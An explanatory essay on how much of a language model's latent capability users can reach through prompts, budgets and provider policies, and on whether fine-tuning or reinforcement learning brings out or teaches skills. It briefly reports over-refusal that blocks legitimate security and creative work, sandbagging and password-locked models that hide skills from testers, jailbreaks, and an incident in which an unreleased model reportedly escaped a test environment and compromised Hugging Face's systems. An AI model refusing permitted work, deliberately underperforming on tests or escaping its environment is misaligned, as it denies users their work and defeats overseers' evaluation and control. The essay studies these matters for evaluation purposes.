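# How much of a language model's latent capability users can direct through prompts and provider policies

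## What latent capability is and what stands between a model and its user

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents that write software with little supervision. A model's results depend a good deal on how people use it. The same model may fail at a problem when one user describes it in a single line, and solve it when another user adds a worked example and lets the model run code. A latent capability is a skill that a model's weights (the numbers that fix how it turns input into output) support but that its ordinary use does not show. Such skills matter to customers, who may be paying for skills they don't get to use, and to safety testers, who may judge a model harmless because they never saw what it could do.

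### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model is made in stages, starting with pre-training. The developer feeds a network vast amounts of text, often with images and audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network predicts wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. If the text is a question, the base model may answer it or may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

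Post-training follows this initial stage and turns the raw model into an assistant or an agent. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples or rewards. The examples might be good answers for the model to imitate. The rewards might follow the preferences of human raters, or come from a program that checks whether mathematics or code is right. Developers also use this stage to train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these "reasoning" models use more computation on each question.

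Post-training gives a model habits as well as skills, including the habit of refusing certain requests. A developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, for example, and the model may then refuse harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. Both the refusal and the skill it hides are stored in the model's weights. To test for that skill, developers can use a helpful-only variant, a version of the model without the trained refusals.

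### How a request reaches the weights

Suppose a customer types a question into an online shop's chat window. The model receives it along with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a provider or app builder places before the user's messages. The shop's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only orders and returns.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, splits these standing instructions into system messages, which come from OpenAI, and developer messages, which come from whoever built the application. It also ranks them. Root rules, which no message can override, stand at the top. System messages come next, then developer messages, then the user's own, and below the user there are only default guidelines on matters such as tone. Text that arrives from a web page or a tool has no authority of its own.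 So if the customer asks the shop's assistant for help with a tax return, the model should follow the shop and decline, however good it is at tax returns. The customer may never learn why. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of system and developer messages, and that even the developers may not know what OpenAI has inserted. (All this describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI's models do not yet fully match. The ranking is that of the October 2025 text; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further update in August 2026.)

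Software then splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the product drops part of it, usually the older part, and the user may not notice. Other settings cap the length of the answer or control how long the model reasons. Together, these limits set the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task. The token budget serves as a measure of how much computation the model can use when it runs.

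The model then uses its weights to generate an answer token by token. If it has tools, it may write a request to one of them, such as a search engine. The tool's result joins the conversation and the model runs again, repeating this process until it ends its turn. A scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. OpenAI calls much the same thing a "harness".

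Many providers add a safety classifier, a separate model that scans requests or answers and triggers a block or a reroute. Rerouting usually means fallback, where a less capable model handles the flagged request. Providers may also run a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. Both versions can have the same weights. For example, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, uses the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5 but has some safeguards lifted.

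For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement to what users encounter besides the model. A poor answer can originate in any of these layers. The user may have worded the request badly, the shop's instructions may have ruled out a good answer, the budget may have run out, or the model may lack the skill. These causes can look much the same to the user.

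### What counts as bringing a skill out

Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show a skill, whether through prompts, examples, tools, more computation or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques that leave the model's weights unchanged. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, put the model in a scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another.

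Official definitions of elicitation are a little loose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the term for both "unlocking" and "enhancing" what an already trained model can do. The US standards agency NIST calls elicitation performance optimisation. But unlocking an ability is different from enhancing it. If a month of extra training gives a model a skill that its weights did not support before, that skill was never latent. The abstract of *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes latent capabilities as ones that "lie dormant unless explicitly elicited", and it counts fine-tuning as a way to elicit them. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal a skill or teach a new one, and a higher score afterwards does not by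 itself show which happened.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance obtainable from a model and the performance observed. Applying this definition requires specifying which methods count towards "obtainable" and whose use of the model counts as "observed". *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report on AI, describes a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

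### Ceilings and gaps

A little notation helps here. Write s(M, e, t) for the score of model M on task t under elicitation method e. A method is the whole arrangement: the wording, the examples, the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and any further training. For a set of methods E, the ceiling is the best score that any method in the set achieves:

C(E) = the maximum of s(M, e, t) over all e in E.

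Three sets matter, each inside the one before. Let A contain every method, fine-tuning included. Let W contain the methods in A that leave the weights alone. Let P contain the methods in W that the provider permits. Shrinking a set can never raise its maximum, so C(A) ≥ C(W) ≥ C(P). Finally, let u be the average score that users reach with the permitted methods they actually choose. The total gap then splits into three parts:

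C(A) − u = [C(A) − C(W)] + [C(W) − C(P)] + [C(P) − u].

The first bracket is the training gap, the performance that only further training can reach. The second is the policy gap, the performance that the provider's restrictions remove. The last is the user gap, the performance that users could reach but fail to find. Clumsy wording is only one reason for the user gap. AISI points out that people who might misuse a model differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computation. Other users differ in the same ways.

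In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a model is asked to find 100 known flaws in a body of software. With every method, including fine-tuning, it finds 80. With the best prompts, tools and budget but no change to its weights, it finds 70. The provider's classifiers block some of the most productive approaches, so the best permitted method finds 55. The average user finds 40.

| Ceiling or score | Invented value | Gap to the next line |
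|---|---|---|
| All methods, C(A) | 80% | 10 points (training) |
| Weights left alone, C(W) | 70% | 15 points (policy) |
| Permitted by the provider, C(P) | 55% | 15 points (user) |
| Average user, u | 40% | |

The policy gap of 15 points measures how much the restrictions lower the best possible user's score. If the provider dropped its restrictions, an average user who never came close to using the blocked methods might only go from 40 to 42.

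The split also depends on the order in which the sets are narrowed. Suppose the provider lets customers fine-tune the model but keeps its classifiers running on the result, and the best score under those conditions is 60 per cent. If we apply the policy first and then remove fine-tuning, policy accounts for 20 points (80 to 60) and the loss of fine-tuning for 5 (60 to 55). The total is still 25, but policy's share rises from 15 points to 20 because the classifiers block some of what fine-tuning could add. Neither order is the correct one, so anyone who reports policy's share has to state which other restrictions were already in place.

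Performance lost to a trained refusal falls in the training gap if a little fine-tuning can recover it but no prompt can, even though the provider chose the refusal. This is because the split sorts performance by what would recover it, which often doesn't show who is responsible for the loss. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They belong in W because they leave the weights unchanged, but they are outside P because the provider does not permit them. A user with a good jailbreak can therefore score above C(P). Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and runs it privately is not subject to a provider's classifier. The policy gap mostly vanishes, and the user can also fine-tune the model.

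Each ceiling also needs a stated budget. With unlimited training, a developer could teach the model almost anything, so we could learn nothing from C(A) about what had been latent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines maximum elicitation as a search for the strongest credible performance "under a defined budget".

### Why a measured ceiling is a lower bound

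A model's measured ceiling is a lower bound on its true ceiling, because a tester tries only dozens or hundreds of the endlessly many possible prompts and scaffolds. OpenAI likewise says that if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result describes performance at that budget and should not be treated as the model's limit.

An incomplete search distorts the parts of the gap as well as the total. If the testers in the invented example miss the best prompt and put C(W) at 65 instead of 70, with the other figures correct, the training gap appears to be 15 points and the policy gap 10. The testers would then wrongly count a skill that a better prompt would have shown as one that only training can reach.

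Some skills could escape almost any search. For example, researchers can train a password-locked model, which hides a skill unless the prompt contains a password. The prompt with the password doesn't change the weights, so it belongs to W and the true ceiling is high, but a tester who doesn't know the password will measure a low one. A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, especially on a test. In both cases the low score comes from the model's own behaviour, and trying more prompts of the usual kind may not raise it much.

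Measured ceilings tend to err on the low side, but noise in test scores can make them too high. If someone tries 200 prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the best result, that score will partly reflect luck. The International Network warns of both this overfitting and underestimation. A model may also have been trained on the answers, or gain points through a shortcut in the scoring. The measured ceiling is therefore a reliable lower bound only to the extent that testers have ruled out these problems.

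### Doing a task once and doing it reliably

The score s used so far is a single percentage, so very different models can have the same score. Suppose two models each find an average of 70 of the 100 flaws per run. The first finds the same 70 every time, while the second has an independent 70 per cent chance of finding each flaw on each run. After five runs, the first has still found only 70. The second has found nearly all 100 at least once, since the chance of missing a given flaw five times is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. But it has found only about 17 of them on every run, since 0.7⁵ is about 0.17.

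Which model is more capable depends on whether anyone can check the answers. If a quick test can confirm a flaw, a user can run the erratic model five times and keep what passes. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Running the model repeatedly and checking the results is an elicitation method too, and belongs in the sets above. Without such a test, a user who receives one answer cannot tell whether it came from a lucky run. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, argues that an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time on a task does not reliably succeed at it, and that a single success may be luck. It treats reliability as separate from capability, and adds that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may do well enough when a person reviews its work but still be unfit to act alone.

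## Four answers to how much users can direct

Almost everyone who writes about latent capability agrees that models can do more than most people get from them. They disagree about what causes the shortfall, and so about what would reduce it. Some writers think developers' training has already brought out most of what a model can do, so outsiders can add little. Others think much capability remains untapped, and that more computation or better methods will bring it out. Researchers who watch people use chatbots tend to attribute the shortfall to users, while critics of strict safeguards attribute it to the provider's rules.

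### Training has already brought out most of it

Developers have good reason to get the most from a model before they sell it, and they have the weights, computing power and staff to do so. By the time an outsider tries a clever prompt, the developer has already made the easy gains.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, tentatively reached a version of this conclusion. It wanted to know how much safety margin testers should add for improvements made after a test by the developer or by someone who steals the weights. It compared the gains from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 with those METR's own staff could add through prompts, tools and a second model that chose among candidate actions. OpenAI's post-training improved the model much more. METR took this as some evidence that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent.

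METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain". Its staff could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and they left many obvious techniques untried. Dangerous skills might also be further from the tasks OpenAI had optimised for, in which case outsiders could gain more on those skills.

Others have held the view with more confidence. Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, published an essay called *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*. Several readers on the forum where it appeared, discussing GPT-5 and models of its generation, disagreed. One guessed that the overhang, or unused capability, had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Developers now train models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This should bring out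 skills fairly well on the kinds of task it covers.

The same reader acknowledged that messy real-world work, where results are hard to check, might be different. We can still estimate a limit on the gap there by assuming that, with better elicitation, the model could do as well on messy tasks as it does on the kinds of task it practised in training. The estimate is crude because nobody knows how well skill carries over from one kind of task to the other.

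In another sceptic's experience, current models often failed to answer questions about unfamiliar code with complicated logic or to fix difficult bugs. To the sceptic, these looked like failures of intelligence that no scaffold would correct. The sceptic also questioned who deserves the credit when elicitation works, since a perfect prompt for one task can take a good deal of human time and insight, and a user who supplies the plan has done part of the work.

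The discussion also produced a test of whether the best models from six, twelve or eighteen months earlier could match the current ones if elicited as well as possible. If they could not, progress has come from better models rather than better use of old ones.

The test is imperfect because a "better model" may be much the same base model with more post-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. Earlier versions may therefore have had latent capability that only the developer could bring out, or they may have lacked the skills until the extra training taught them. One of the sceptics conceded that the success of reasoning models showed that earlier post-training had left much latent capability unused.

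### A large reserve remains

Alfour argues that AI companies, because they are racing, mostly build the next model instead of studying the one they have. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. In a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of GPT-4's capabilities at release. Alfour expects people to get more out of today's models too, as they find better prompts, scaffolds and ways to fine-tune, and learn more about how the models work internally.

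Alfour sees this as a safety problem. Many safety policies require a developer to act when tests show that a model has reached a red line. If the model has a large reserve of capability that the tests don't reveal, it may have passed that line long before the tests show it.

One sceptic asked for an example of something useful that current models could do but that nobody had yet got them to do. Alfour replied that failing to think of one means little unless you have tried to get more out of models yourself, or followed people who tried and failed. Alfour also predicted that in three years people will know how to do much more with today's models, just as they now do with models from three years ago. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a capability that nobody can yet identify looks the same as one that doesn't exist.

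AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers a case that is easier to check because it relies on existing methods. AISI gave agents much larger token budgets than testers usually allow, and many kept improving. AISI concludes that capability is a curve that rises with the computation a model may use, and that a single score is one point on that curve.

The choice of token budget matters more for some tasks than for others. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. A tester may then blame the model for a failure caused by the budget. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so testers who never raise the budget can miss more capability with each generation. AISI expects that as tokens get cheaper, most people will be able to afford results that are too expensive for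 them today.

Extra computation doesn't help on every task. It helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Alfour and AISI describe rather different reserves of capability. Anyone with enough money can draw on the first today by buying more tokens, while the second depends on methods that have not been invented yet. One of Alfour's sceptics accepted that more computation would help but objected mainly to the price, arguing that matching the performance of models six to twelve months away might be possible but would be impractically expensive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gives more reason for optimism about cost. It reports that some improvements made after training matched the gain from five to twenty times more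 training computation, for less than one per cent of the price.

### The user is the limit

Most people never get near these ceilings. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* that people without AI expertise mostly struggle to design prompts. Researchers in human-computer interaction now use the term "gulf of envisioning" for the gap between what users intend and the prompts they write. To close this gap, users have to imagine what the model could do, what information it needs and how it will interpret the prompt.

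Directing a model through prompts is hard, even for people who know the technology. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), which reviews research on programming with AI, reports that the quality of the output depends more on how well the user describes the task than on how difficult the task is. Vague prompts produce generic results, while very specific ones can constrain the model too much. Users who have no correct answer to compare with revise by guesswork and lose track of what worked.

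Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that users often don't know what they want. People work out their goals as they go along, and much of what they want is hard to put into words. Skill at writing prompts can't solve this, because users can't ask for what they haven't yet realised. For example, someone who is burnt out may ask a chatbot for productivity tips, get them, and leave satisfied without having found the real problem.

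In this account, some users overestimate the model because it sounds fluent, and expect it to fill in whatever they leave out. Others underestimate it and use only a few generic commands, although it could take on very specific roles if they asked.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that members of the public were no better at choosing the right care for a described patient with a chatbot's help than with their usual sources, although the chatbots did well on their own. Users left out important symptoms, and when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, they often didn't include it in their answer. Asking a better question would help with the missing symptoms, but not with choosing the right condition from the chatbot's suggestions.

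AI companies have taken up a version of this view. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. (Alfour's overhang differs in including what even the best users cannot yet get.) OpenAI says that people need the ability and incentive to use the tools in real work, as well as access to them. Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports a similar complaint from OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, that workers give AI tasks that are too small, such as a web search, or far too big. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who think users are the bottleneck.

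As evidence of a capability gap, OpenAI reports that its heaviest users use several times as much of the model's reasoning as typical users do. This measures effort rather than results, and OpenAI calls it an imperfect proxy. A person with no hard problems to solve doesn't need the extra reasoning. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a capability gap lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it lacks a clear product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want for a definite purpose.

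Anthropic (2026) comes closer to measuring results, with evidence that experienced users of Claude are more likely to get successful responses. The paper suggests that these users have learned better habits, but some of the difference could arise because people who do badly with Claude stop using it.

### The provider is the limit

Skill and money may not help a user whose subject the provider has restricted. Bianco (2026) makes this complaint in *The safety penalty* on behalf of computer security teams, who routinely take apart malicious software and explain how attacks work. A model may refuse to help with this work because the requests look harmful, so the analyst has to do it by hand, possibly in the middle of an attack.

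Bianco's main example comes from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch because hosting open-weight models is its business, but most organisations would have been unable to.

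Attackers, meanwhile, can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. Bianco argues that strict safeguards were once worth accepting in exchange for much better reasoning, but that open-weight models have closed most of the gap while models such as Claude Fable have arrived with tighter restrictions. Defenders therefore accept more restrictions for a smaller advantage. Bianco wants security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted model in reserve.

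People with no interest in hacking also make complaints of this kind. Several came in response to *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, a post in which Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, laid out the company's plans for the year and promised to make its models more useful. One reader building an application preferred a flat refusal to a "safe" answer that quietly departed from the request. Another had asked for notes on a novel about a war-weary nation, and the model returned a happy population throwing parades. These anecdotes don't show how often such things happen.

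One argument for restrictions is that a provider usually cannot tell who is asking. A request to explain a working exploit (a way to use a software flaw in an attack) may look the same whether it comes from a security team or a criminal. Bianco accepts that guardrails make sense for the general public and can help keep agents in check. Guardrails can be worthwhile even if skilled attackers get around them, because they may still stop less skilled ones.

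Uncertainty about latent capability strengthens the case, because a provider that waits for tests to demonstrate the danger may act too late. Clark concluded in 2023 that nobody can know the full extent of a model's possible misuse without knowing the full extent of its capabilities. One reader who doubted that the overhang was growing still thought it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation could make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

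Trusted access, like the kind Anthropic offers for Claude Mythos 5, is the obvious compromise. It helps the organisations that are accepted, but does little for a small company that needs urgent help with an intrusion and has never applied.

### How the views fit together

The four views conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different people and tasks. METR asked what skilled testers could add to GPT-4's performance on tasks that mostly had checkable answers, while Bean and colleagues asked what the public could get from a medical chatbot. Expert effort can add little to a model's best performance even when ordinary users fall far short of it. In the notation of the previous section, the user gap C(P) − u can be large whatever the size of the other two gaps. Bianco's view concerns the policy gap, C(W) − C(P), which may be close to zero for essays and very large for malware.

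Some of the disagreement also arises because the tests used models from different periods. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that until recently extra budget rarely changed results, because models lost track of their work and could not recover from mistakes. This began to change with the models of November 2025. METR's agents in 2024 had likewise stopped improving before they ran out of tokens. METR and AISI may therefore both be right, METR about GPT-4 and AISI about its successors.

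The causes also overlap. Post-training produces both skills and refusals, so the developer can narrow one gap and widen another in the same stage. Jo and colleagues also attribute some of users' trouble to post-training, because it rewards models for producing a finished answer at once. A model that first helped people work out what they needed might give the same people better results. Jo and colleagues add that a single text box encourages one-shot requests, and that a flat subscription makes each hasty prompt feel free.

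Some disagreements remain. If a skilled user can get much more from a current model at a reasonable price, Alfour's sceptics are wrong about that model. If a better product would close most of the user gap, telling people to learn prompting is poor advice. And if restrictions mostly stop harmless people while attackers go elsewhere, the restrictions are hard to defend.

### Questions the evidence can bear on

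1. Does further training bring out a skill or teach it? *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats this distinction as essential to capability evaluation and safety.

2. How much can a user gain from better wording, and can people learn it? Alfour thinks that an hour spent learning and experimenting with prompts still brings massive returns. *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* gives a more modest picture. A simple aid to prompting improved the answers that lay people received, but left them below the required standard for health information.

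3. Do tools and scaffolds still matter once a developer has trained a model to use them? METR's result suggests that they add little. But Epoch AI holds that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the scaffold affects the score as much as the model's raw capability does. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a striking case, in which the developers of a test of scientific reproducibility declared it solved after someone ran the same model in a different scaffold and they corrected some grading errors.

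4. Is the reserve growing or shrinking? More reinforcement learning should shrink it on the tasks that developers train for. AISI's results suggest that the part hidden by small budgets has grown, at least in cybersecurity, though AISI notes that METR's results may not show the same pattern for all software tasks. One participant in the overhang discussion raised a further possibility, that present elicitation methods will gradually work less well as models advance, and that the failures will look quite ordinary.

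5. When a person and a model fail together, which of them needs to change? *Feedback by Design* (2026) finds fault on both sides: unclear answers discourage users from giving useful corrections, and poor corrections lead to more bad answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls for models that understand users better as well as interfaces that make them easier to guide. Simo likewise treats the gap as something for products to close. One way to find out is to give similar people a newer model and see whether they do better. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether they would, even if the newer model scored higher on medical tests.

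6. Does the ordinary training of commercial models put any skill beyond the reach of the prompts a user is likely to try, as password-locked models show is possible?

7. How much legitimate work do providers' restrictions stop, and do users know when it happens? Refusal rates would help to answer the first part, but they leave out answers that a provider has quietly made worse, which is why a dispute over hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 matters here.

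8. Can evaluators find out how much they have missed? Alfour sees a dilemma for them. If they elicit poorly, they create false confidence, and if they elicit well and publish their methods, they help to make models more capable. Sceptics reply that testers can put useful limits on the gap without discovering every method, and whether those limits hold depends a good deal on the answers to the other questions.

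## Does training bring out a skill or teach it?

When a model passes a test only after fine-tuning, the scores alone don't show whether the training brought out a skill or taught it. If the skill was latent, the original model had a large elicitation gap and its first result was misleading. If the training taught the skill, there was no gap and the first result was accurate.

Whether training brings out a skill or teaches it also affects who can access the skill. Bringing out a latent skill may take only a handful of examples and a little computation, so people with few resources could do it. Teaching a skill usually takes much more of both.

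### How little training is enough

One approach is to restrict the training and see how much of the improvement remains. Full fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's weights, or parameters, which often number in the billions. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues instead trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters.

They found that 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95 per cent. As the number of parameters increased, the share of the gap recovered rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, fitting a logistic curve. The pattern held across several kinds of task and model families, including reasoning models.

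The result suggests that training elicits the skill, because so few parameters can't store much. If each parameter holds 32 bits, 100 hold at most 400 bytes, about enough for a short paragraph of text. A broad skill seems unlikely to fit in that space. More plausibly, the trained parameters steer the model towards a skill that the other weights already support.

However, training 10 to 100 parameters closed half the gap only in the best case. Some of the early gain may also come from learning the expected answer format, which is rather trivial to elicit. And the number of parameters is a crude measure of what the model learned, since a 32-bit parameter may store far less than 32 bits of information.

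### Counting the bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Donoway and three co-authors, tries to measure the information itself. Suppose we fine-tune a model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before the model trains on a question, we record the probability p that it gives to the correct answer and convert this to a cost of −log₂ p bits. A blind guess among four options costs 2 bits, and near-certainty costs almost nothing.
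2. We train the model on that question, move to the next, and add up the costs as we go.
3. When training ends, we measure the finished model's average cost on new questions of the same kind, and multiply it by 1,000.
4. We subtract this figure from the total in step 2. The difference is the excess description length, or EDL.

In symbols, with n training examples, a cost ℓᵢ for example i just before the model trains on it, and an average cost L for the finished model on new examples:

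EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

The paper explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the model. Alice has the questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions. Alice sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. Both then train their copies on that answer. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent any weights. Alice would have needed some of the bits she sent even with the finished model. The rest are the information the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

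Suppose two models each train on 1,000 questions. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.2 bits, so they would score the same on tests before and after training, but their EDLs differ. One drops to 0.2 bits after ten questions and stays there. Its total is 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.2 = 218 bits, so its EDL is 218 − 200 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 1.1 bits over the whole run, so its EDL is 1,100 − 200 = 900 bits.

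A small value suggests elicitation because the model only needed enough information to work out which of its existing skills to use, and one well-chosen example can rule out many possibilities. Teaching tends to take more information because the model has to learn many separate pieces. If a task depends on 100 concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to see them all.

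A small EDL doesn't always mean elicitation, however. If the answers in the training set are random, the model has nothing general to learn and the EDL is about zero, so we also have to look at how much the model improved. The EDL can also be small when the examples teach the model a simple new rule. Suppose I want a model to choose, from any two poems, the one that mentions the sun. A few examples would be enough. The model could already spot the word, but it couldn't have known that I cared about it.

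The paper supports the link between a small EDL and a latent skill with simplified examples and experiments, not a general proof. It proves that EDL is never negative on average if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source and no training step is expected to make the model worse. The second condition can fail if the steps are too large or training goes on too long. Another theorem relates EDL to an older measure as the model approaches the best performance it could achieve, but the paper gives no rate of convergence for neural networks. EDL also depends on the training algorithm. The analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees the correct answers, and doesn't yet extend to reinforcement learning.

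*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a model to reach a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. In the most convincing experiment, researchers first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication in a particular notation, so they knew what the models had learned. The information needed for the target task then fell, as it should, by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

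### Rare successes

Reinforcement learning needs a different test because the model learns from its own attempts. If it never succeeds, a reward for correct answers gives it nothing to learn from. So reinforcement learning may only make the model do more often what it could already do occasionally.

To investigate this, researchers compare pass@k before and after training. If each of the k attempts independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

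pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 2 per cent chance per try, pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Someone who asks once will almost always see a failure, while someone who can check 100 answers will usually find a correct one. (If the model tends to repeat the same mistake, the attempts aren't independent and the true figure will be lower.)

Training can raise a model's score on one try while lowering its score over many tries. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance per try of solving each of 100 problems. Reinforcement learning raises this to 90 per cent on 80 of them but leaves the model with no chance on the other 20. Its score on one try rises from 2 to 72 per cent. With 100 tries at each problem, though, the base model solves about 87 problems and the trained model only 80.

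Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which began the current dispute. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on one try, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In one training run, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

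With many tries, a model may get some answers right by luck, since bad reasoning can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning. The programming results are also evidence against lucky guessing, because code is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

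Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, and it raised performance at both small and large values of k. So training can teach new reasoning. Yue and colleagues' claim concerns reinforcement learning as developers practised it at the time, and they left open whether much more of it would change the result.

### What the replies found

Later work on small open models mostly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gave a base model 64 tries at each of 29 school mathematics problems that the model had got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29, but these successes weren't very rare, since it was right on about 24 per cent of single tries. The paper also concludes that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

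Some of the gain from training has little to do with reasoning. A model that runs out of tokens before it answers scores zero, even if it was on its way to the right answer. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, and separated the effect of finishing within the token budget from that of answering correctly. At tight budgets, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change in scores. On one group of problems, a larger budget raised the starting models' score from 44 to 80 per cent, above the trained models' 68 per cent.

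Yang also compared the number of problems that only the trained model could solve with the number that only its starting model could. The net gain in score was at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five (3.5 per cent) still qualified after Yang sampled more answers or read the reasoning. However, all 20 models had already learned to reason at length before this training, so it may have had less to add.

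Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in an answer training makes a difference. They ran a small base model alongside its trained version on 120 competition mathematics problems. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' choices of next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. These substitutions affected only about 4 per cent of tokens but recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training. The base model alone scored 10.0 per cent, the mixture 18.4 and the trained model 19.3.

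Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain, and someone who controls how the answer starts could do this without training. The later substitutions are harder to interpret because each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. When the researchers used the base model's preferred tokens at the points of disagreement, most of the extra benefit disappeared. The base model could evidently carry out much of a good solution but chose badly at a few important points. I don't think it is clear whether learning to choose well at those points counts as a new skill.

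The best evidence for teaching comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what a model has already practised. Qu (2026) recounts in *Primitives and Paths* that Yuan and colleagues trained models on functions f and g but withheld f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the two functions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can build complex reasoning from simpler steps the base model could already do.

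Qu's own experiment shows when this works. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught small models both operations, gave some of them worked combinations as well, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, on new combinations:

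| Training before reinforcement learning | Success on one try, before → after | Success within 64 tries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| The same, plus 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

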